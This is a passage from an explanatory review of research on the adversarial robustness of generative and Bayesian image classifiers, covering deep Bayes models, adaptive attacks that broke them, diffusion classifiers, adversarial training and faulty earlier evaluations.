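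Li and colleagues therefore built hybrid classifiers for CIFAR-10, training the deep Bayes models on internal features instead of pixels. The features came from VGG16, a convolutional network that someone else had already trained. The hybrids classified between 88% and 94% of clean images correctly, close to VGG16's 93.6%.

Under PGD at an epsilon of 0.01, VGG16 kept 18.8% accuracy, and the GBZ hybrid kept 61.1% when it used features from a middle layer. At 0.02, VGG16 kept 0.6% and GBZ kept 38.3%. With features from a layer near the output, GBZ kept only 6.1% at 0.02. DBX, a discriminative model, kept 3.0% with the middle-layer features, so the features alone don't explain GBZ's result.

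Like the GPDNN, the hybrid relies on features that an attacker may be able to manipulate, as Li and colleagues acknowledged.

### The evidence on gradient masking

Li and colleagues argued that gradient masking did not explain their results. They checked whether a black-box attack beat a white-box one, one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues had described.

They trained ordinary convolutional networks as substitutes for each victim, attacked the substitutes, and tried the resulting images on the victim. The black-box attacker could only query the victim for labels, while the stronger "grey-box" attacker also knew the training data. With PGD on MNIST at 0.3, GBZ kept 70.7% accuracy in the black-box test and 55.3% in the grey-box test, compared with 32.5% under the white-box attack. The other generative models showed the same pattern. SPSA, which estimates gradients by querying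 the model at randomly shifted inputs, was also less effective than the white-box attacks.

However, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* says a substitute should be as similar as possible to the defended model, and a convolutional network is not much like a generative classifier. Li and colleagues' appendix has a better test. They took the images on which PGD had fooled GFZ at 0.3 and gave them to GBZ, which classified only 28.6% correctly, compared with 32.5% when PGD attacked it directly. The first figure leaves out the few images on which the attack on GFZ failed, so the two are not strictly comparable. Still, a white-box attack that worked properly should reduce accuracy much more than images made to fool another model.

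The SPSA result is weak evidence too. According to the same guide, gradient-free attacks tend to fail against randomised models, and a deep Bayes classifier draws new values of z for every prediction.

Some of the published accuracies are also higher than a complete attack would allow. At an epsilon of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image plain grey, because every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the middle. All images are then identical, so no classifier can do better than chance, which is about 10% for ten digits. FGSM left GBZ with 27.2% accuracy at this epsilon and DBX with 36.0%. FGSM therefore missed many adversarial examples, but this does not prove gradient masking, because FGSM takes only one step.

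PGD reduced GBZ's accuracy to 11.6%, close to chance, at a perturbation limit of 0.5. But it took 40 steps of 0.01, so it could move a pixel at most 0.4 from where it started and could not search the whole permitted range. Even at a limit of 0.3, a pixel that started at one end of its range could not reach the other. The guide suggests doubling the number of steps to check whether an attack has converged, and mentions 100 to 1,000 steps as typical for CIFAR-10 at far smaller perturbations.

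The CW attack has no fixed limit on the perturbation. Li and colleagues ran it with different weights on misclassification relative to the size of the change. Even at a weight of 1,000, GBZ kept 66.6% accuracy on MNIST. An attacker who can change pixels freely could replace a 4 with a real 9, so accuracy this high suggests the attack failed to find changes that would have caused misclassification.

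Li and colleagues also tested MIM against DBX at an epsilon of 0.9 and found that it succeeded on every image. They took this as evidence against gradient masking, but the test is very easy because an epsilon of 0.5 is already enough to erase the image. At 0.3, the grey-box version of MIM was more effective against DBX than the white-box version, leaving 14.1% accuracy instead of 19.7%.

This evidence shows that GBZ's PGD figures are too high, but not that the generative models had no real robustness. MIM used their gradients effectively on MNIST, and they kept their lead on airplanes and frogs under that attack. Even if the models had shown none of the usual warning signs of gradient masking, that would not have established that their robustness was real. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that these signs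 miss some cases and are not a conclusive test.

### A concurrent generative classifier for MNIST

A group in Tübingen developed a similar model at about the same time and attacked it with a wider range of methods. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model, called analysis by synthesis (ABS). It uses a separate variational autoencoder for each digit and chooses the digit whose autoencoder fits the image best.

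ABS differs from deep Bayes mainly in how it finds z. An attacker can fool the encoder just like any other network, so Schott and colleagues used it only in training. At test time, ABS tries 8,000 random values of z for each class and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. This procedure also prevents an attacker from computing the classifier's gradients directly. Schott and colleagues conceded that this might give ABS an unfair advantage, so they tested it with attacks that use estimated gradients, attacks that need only the predicted label, and a new attack that moves an image towards what another digit's autoencoder would generate.

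ABS was robust to changes of limited Euclidean length. With a limit of 1.5, it kept 80% accuracy under the best attack for each image, compared with 35% for a network that Mądry's group had trained on adversarial examples and 8% for an ordinary network. Schott and colleagues also proved that the shortest successful change had an average length of at least 0.69, assuming that the search for z finds the true optimum.

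With changes limited to 0.3 per pixel, the setting in which GBZ was tested, ABS had an accuracy of only 8% against all the attacks combined. Its accuracy against the most effective single attack was 13%, so testing with that attack alone would have overstated its robustness. The adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 88%.

Rounding every pixel to black or white raised the accuracy of ABS to 77% and that of an ordinary convolutional network from 0% to 64%, twice GBZ's accuracy under PGD. Most MNIST pixels are already nearly black or white, so rounding erases most changes smaller than 0.5. High robust accuracy on MNIST therefore doesn't require a good model of digits. In a preliminary test on natural images, ABS classified only 54% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly.

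### Attacking the classifier and the detector together

The main deep Bayes experiments were not adaptive, because the attacks ignored both the detectors and the random sampling of z. In an appendix, Li and colleagues designed a PGD attack that takes account of both. It looks for a perturbation η that minimises

Σ log p_k(y | x + η) + λ max(0, Φ(x + η) − δ)

The first term sums the log probability of the true label over random draws of z. In the second term, Φ is the detector's statistic and δ is its threshold, so the penalty is zero when the image would pass the detector. The weight λ sets how much evading the detector matters relative to causing a misclassification.

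Accounting for the random draws alone made the attack much stronger. With λ at 0 and an epsilon of 0.2 on MNIST, GBZ's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 35.5%, although the logit detector caught most of the successful attacks. Raising λ lowered the detection rate but also made misclassification less common. Li and colleagues concluded from this trade-off that the attack could not break both the classifier and the detector at once.

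An attack succeeds only if the classifier mislabels an image and the detector misses it, which happens at a rate of (1 − accuracy) × (1 − detection rate). The table applies this formula to the published figures for GBZ and the logit detector.

| Weight λ | Accuracy | Detection rate | Undetected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6.0% |
| 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22.3% |
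| 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8.4% |

At the most effective of these weights, the attack beat both parts of the defence on 22.3% of the images. An attacker could also try all four weights on each image and keep any result that works, so the true success rate is at least that high and probably higher. The trade-off that Li and colleagues described does limit the attack, but it does not prevent it.

The marginal detector was easier to evade. With λ at 0.1, the same formula gives an undetected success rate of 33% for GBZ. At that weight, the rate for the KL detector was about 5%. The KL detector also caught 91% of the successful attacks that targeted the marginal detector, so combining detectors might have helped. However, each of these attacks targeted only one detector, whereas an adaptive attack on a combined defence would have to target all of them.

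On airplanes and frogs, the logit detector gave little protection. At an epsilon of 0.1 and a λ of 1, GBZ kept 58.5% accuracy and the detector caught 7.8% of the successful attacks, so about 38% of all attacks succeeded undetected. For GBY, just under 70% did. Trying to evade the detector gained the attacker little against GBY, since the original PGD attack, which ignored the detector, already succeeded undetected on 65% of the images.

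Li and colleagues found that changing λ from 0.1 to 10,000 made almost no difference on this task. They suggested that the attack kept finding the same "hole", a region where the model gives high probability to images that it misclassifies. They blamed the way the models score images, which uses squared differences between pixels, a poor measure of whether a natural image looks realistic. If they were right, the adversarial images were on the manifold as the model had learned it, and a detector based on the model's own probabilities could not have flagged them. Li and colleagues called their evidence initial and said they were not claiming robustness to all possible attacks.

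## Retests with stronger attacks, 2020 onwards

By 2020, nearly every paper proposing a defence tested it against an adaptive attack, but the attacks were often weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and broke all of them, at least partially. One was deep Bayes, for which they used the code and trained models that Li and colleagues had released. They attacked GBZ together with the KL detector, which rejects inputs with unusual class probabilities.

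### The retest of GBZ

GBZ's accuracy fell below 5% on MNIST at an epsilon of 0.3, and below 5% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, or about 0.031. The MNIST figure is close to the 5.6% that MIM had produced in 2019. The CIFAR-10 figure was more surprising because the GBZ hybrid had kept 38.3% accuracy at 0.02, and the larger epsilon probably explains only part of the drop.

The KL detector caught only 20% of the attacked MNIST images and 10% of the CIFAR-10 ones, even when the attack didn't target it. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the classifier and detector together, they succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image. On MNIST, each run of the attack had a 90% chance of getting a given image past both. The joint attack from 2019 had a success rate of about 5% against this detector, though at an epsilon of 0.2.

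The remaining 10% on MNIST came from the classifier's randomness. GBZ's random draws of z make its scores vary so much that it misclassifies a clean test image 5 to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same unaltered image repeatedly and have an even chance of an error within 7 to 14 tries. Drawing more samples would solve this but make each prediction slower. When Tramèr and colleagues kept the random draws the same for every prediction, which did not change GBZ's accuracy on clean images, their attack succeeded every time.

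They also found out why the classifier was so easy to fool. GBZ's score for a class combines four terms: how well z reconstructs the image, how well z predicts the label, how probable z is under the prior, and how probable z is under the encoder. Only the label term differed much between classes, so the model of the image hardly affected the decision. If the label term favours 4 over 9 by 5 points and the other three together favour 4 by 0.2, an attacker can make the classifier prefer 9 by reversing the label term alone.

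GBZ's structure may explain this, although Tramèr and colleagues did not give a reason. The image depends only on z, and the encoder uses the image to propose z, so it can propose a z that reconstructs a 4 well even when it is given the label 9. The reconstruction term is then about the same for every class and cancels in the softmax, which leaves a small network that predicts the label from z, much as a discriminative classifier would.

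On CIFAR-10, the attack exploited the hybrid's reliance on VGG16's features. It altered images so that their features resembled those of another class, and neither the classifier nor the detector could distinguish the altered images from real images of that class.

The retest did not target the marginal and logit detectors, the two that need a generative model. It therefore does not settle how well an image's probability works as a warning signal, although the 2019 attack had already evaded both detectors on a sizeable share of MNIST images. Tramèr and colleagues said that some versions of the underlying techniques might still improve robustness. Twelve of the thirteen research teams acknowledged that the attacks worked.

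*Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) builds on the approach with another generative hybrid that uses VGG16 features. The model kept more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at an epsilon of 0.05. That is higher than the accuracy of the best adversarially trained networks at a smaller epsilon of 0.031, so it would be remarkable if it held up under an attack on the features like the one that broke GBZ.

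### Would a better image model help?

*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) shows with a counterexample that a generative classifier can be wrong even when its model fits the data almost perfectly. So although GBZ may have failed because variational autoencoders model images poorly, a better model might not have prevented the failure.

The example has two equally common classes of points in d dimensions. Nearly all of class 0 lies in a thin shell between radius 1 and radius 1 + Δ, with a small share λ₁ inside radius 1. Nearly all of class 1 lies between radius 2 and radius 3, with an even smaller share λ₂ inside radius 1. The model is exactly right about class 1. Its only mistake is to spread class 0 evenly over the whole ball of radius 1 + Δ. In high dimensions almost all of a ball's volume is near its surface, so the model expects almost no class 0 points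 inside radius 1. For a point there, the probability of class 0 is:

- in truth, λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂)
- according to the model, 1 / (1 + λ₂(1 + Δ)^d)

With 784 dimensions, a Δ of 0.1, a λ₁ of 1% and a λ₂ of 0.01%, the true probability is 99%, but the model's probability is less than 1 in 10²⁸. Moving a class 0 point about 0.1 inwards from the shell therefore turns a correct prediction into an extremely confident mistake.

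Yet the KL divergence from the model to the true distribution is below 0.01. The reverse divergence, which maximum likelihood training minimises, is about 0.35, or less than 0.0005 per dimension. The error has little effect on the usual measures of fit because it affects a region where data are rare, but an attacker can deliberately choose inputs from that region.

The counterexample proves only that a good fit does not guarantee robustness, so better models might still be more robust in practice. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, using a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. Their classifier adds noise to an image at many levels, and the model predicts that noise once for each class. The average squared error for a class gives a lower bound on the log probability of the image under that class, so a softmax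 over the negative errors gives the class probabilities.

In theory, an ideal version would keep 100% accuracy, but Chen and colleagues' definition of the ideal model almost guaranteed this result. They defined it as one that fits the test images perfectly as well as the training images. Such a model labels an input by its distance from the known images of each class, and an attacked image is still very close to its original.

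The trained model did much worse, so Chen and colleagues added a step called likelihood maximisation. Before the model classifies an image, this step changes each pixel by up to 8/255 to make the image more probable under the diffusion model. The table gives accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images, both clean and attacked with an epsilon of 8/255. The attacks were based on AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

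| Classifier | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| SBGC, an earlier generative classifier | 95.04% | 0.00% |
| HybViT, an earlier generative classifier | 95.90% | 0.00% |
| JEM, an earlier generative classifier | 92.90% | 8.20% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% |
| Diffusion classifier with likelihood maximisation | 89.85% | 75.67% |
| Best adversarially trained network | 93.36% | 70.90% |

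The first four rows suggest that a better image model helps, but not nearly enough. The 75.67% figure is less certain. With 512 images, each of the two highest figures has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The exact gradient also took too much memory to compute for the full five steps of likelihood maximisation, so Chen and colleagues used an approximation. With a single step they could test both, and accuracy was 69.53% under attack with the exact gradient and 69.92% with the approximation. This is reassuring, but they did not attack the five-step version with the exact gradient.

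Diffusion purification, a related defence, gives another reason for caution. It adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. This was supposed to return adversarial images to the manifold of natural ones. Chen and colleagues reduced the accuracy of DiffPure, the best-known version, from the published 71.29% to 44.53% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

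Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, then found errors in how earlier tests had computed gradients. They also objected that those tests purified each attacked image only once, although the outcome is random. After they corrected both problems, the robust accuracy of diffusion purification fell below 17.19%. A different attack, which makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels and has no fixed limit per pixel, reduced it to about zero. *TARO* (2026) also reports 0.0% for two standard purifiers under that attack, although its own modified purifier was much more robust.

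Kassis and colleagues argued that purification fails because the diffusion model is a network that an attacker can also manipulate. An attack on the whole system makes the model produce adversarial images instead of natural ones. Their results do not refute the diffusion classifier, which makes its final decision by Bayes' rule. But likelihood maximisation is also a form of purification, as Chen and colleagues noted, and it accounts for about 40 of the 76 percentage points.

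A mathematical guarantee would avoid the problem of weak attacks. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) adapts diffusion classifiers to randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image to calculate a size of change below which no attack can alter the label. Kassis and colleagues point out that such guarantees cover only small changes and can take thousands of samples per image.

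### Adversarial training as the standard of comparison

Adversarial training, the method that Mądry's group made prominent, is now the usual yardstick. It trains the network on attacked images, which it generates afresh as the weights change:

min over weights θ of Σ max L(f_θ(x′), y)

The inner maximization is a search, usually with PGD, for the permitted image x′ with the highest loss L. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

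In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that reached 72.03% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 95.13% on clean images. The classifier uses no generative model at test time, but diffusion models supplied 50 million synthetic images for its training, along with internal features for it to imitate. In the same study, a smaller network trained without the synthetic images or the features had 55.27% robust accuracy.

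RobustBench, the main public ranking, excludes defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop at test time, because adaptive attacks often break them. Deep Bayes and the diffusion classifier with likelihood maximisation would both be ineligible. Diffusion classifiers are also slow because they denoise each image repeatedly.

Recent attempts to make classifiers robust without adversarial training have had problems similar to those of earlier attempts. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) presents classifiers built on a diffusion model's internal features as robust without it. When Huang and colleagues averaged over the model's randomness during the attack, robust accuracy dropped substantially. With the randomness removed, such features resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network's, but they still needed adversarial training to be competitive. *Your Classifier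 Can Do More* (2025) describes energy-based classifiers such as JEM as far less robust than adversarially trained ones, and combines the two methods.

### Bayesian neural networks under attack

Several studies of Bayesian neural networks had supported the other form of the hypothesis, that a model's uncertainty about its own function would protect it. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) re-examined that evidence and ran new tests.

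Their most important comparison used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method that gets closer to exact Bayesian averaging than dropout does. If earlier networks had failed only because their approximations were crude, HMC should have done better. HMC needs so much computation that the network had only about 100,000 weights. They also tested dropout and two forms of variational inference, which fit a simpler distribution to the plausible weights or to the functions those weights produce. The table gives results on MNIST at an epsilon of 0.3.

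| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.26% | 21.44% | 0.57% | 60.2 |
| Dropout | 99.39% | 10.19% | 0.52% | 27.3 |
| Variational, over weights | 99.21% | 2.60% | 0.64% | 20.3 |
| Variational, over functions | 99.27% | 41.94% | 0.60% | 17.5 |
| Ordinary network | 99.34% | 37.18% | 1.10% | – |

None of the Bayesian networks was more robust to PGD than the ordinary one. The paper's appendix gives the HMC network's clean accuracy as about 96% instead of 99.26%, but the difference hardly matters because PGD reduces the network's accuracy to less than 1%. On CIFAR-10, where HMC required too much computation, the other Bayesian networks had between 4.2% and 5.3% accuracy under attack, compared with 4.7% for an ordinary network.

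The detection score measures how well uncertainty flags attacked images. Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over rejection rates from 0 to 99%. If the attack always fools the classifier, a perfect detector scores 87.5, a random one scores 50, and one that rejects every clean image first scores 12.5. The scores in the table are for an attack that first causes a mistake and then lowers the predictive entropy.

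Three of the four networks did worse than random, so they were more certain about attacked images than about clean ones. HMC stayed somewhat better than random on MNIST, but fell to 41.3 on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. Its MNIST score under FGSM had been 86.7. Many early tests relied on FGSM, and so could make Bayesian uncertainty look like an excellent detector.

Attackers could also easily manipulate networks' uncertainty about unfamiliar images, the area where the GPDNN had done best. Feng and colleagues mixed digits with clothing images and altered the clothing images to make networks trained on MNIST confident about them. The dropout network's score fell from 83.9 to 20.0, and HMC's fell from 83.9 to 47.2.

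### Errors in the earlier tests

These results contradict a 2020 study by Carbone and colleagues, which reported that an HMC network kept 97.0% accuracy on MNIST under PGD. Feng and colleagues found mistakes in the study's published code. After they corrected the code, the HMC network's accuracy fell to 2.19% and a variational network's fell from 93.8% to 0.07%.

One mistake was applying the softmax twice. An ordinary network usually outputs raw scores, and the attack software applies the softmax. A Bayesian network has to average probabilities across its different weight settings, so it has already applied a softmax. If the software applies another, it treats those probabilities as scores. With ten classes, a prediction of 100% becomes e / (e + 9), or 23%, and each 0% becomes 8.5%.

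The attack is designed to raise the loss, which is the negative log of the true label's probability. Normally the loss can rise from 0 without limit as the network becomes more confidently wrong. After a second softmax, it can only range from 1.46 to 2.46. The loss also then depends on the original probability instead of its logarithm, so it flattens out when that probability is close to 0 as well as close to 1.

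These networks produced such large scores before the first softmax that many gradients came out as exactly zero. FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign, so small gradients need not stop them, but a zero gradient gives them no direction to follow. The code also averaged the gradients of the separate networks' losses, when it should have taken the gradient of the loss for their averaged prediction. The result was accidental gradient masking. Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while computing the attack, then tested the resulting images on the unaltered network.

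They found a double softmax in the code for every study they re-examined, including Smith and Gal's work on detecting attacked photographs of cats and dogs. That code had two other faults:

- It left batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using averages over a batch, in training mode. The clean, attacked and noisy images went through in separate batches, so the detector could pick up on differences between the batches.
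- It limited the pixels of the noisy comparison images to between 0 and 1, although the scale ran from 0 to 255. This wiped out most of their content and made them look alike, so the network was misleadingly certain about them.

With these faults corrected, uncertainty detected attacked images no better than chance. Mutual information, which Smith and Gal had favoured, was no better than predictive entropy.

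The theory behind Carbone and colleagues' study concerns an idealised Bayesian network with unlimited data, for which the averaged gradient vanishes on the data manifold. Roughly, networks that agree on the data can slope in different directions away from it, and these slopes cancel out, leaving no direction for an attack that follows the averaged gradient. Feng and colleagues did not dispute this theory. They trained their HMC network on only 10,000 images, so its failure does not contradict a result about the idealised case. It does mean that the predicted protection does not extend to networks of the size they could test. They left open whether larger HMC networks would be more robust.

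More recent work no longer relies on Bayesian averaging alone. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) builds a model of the attacker into the training of Bayesian networks. Its tests include Feng and colleagues' two-stage attack, with adversarial training as the baseline.
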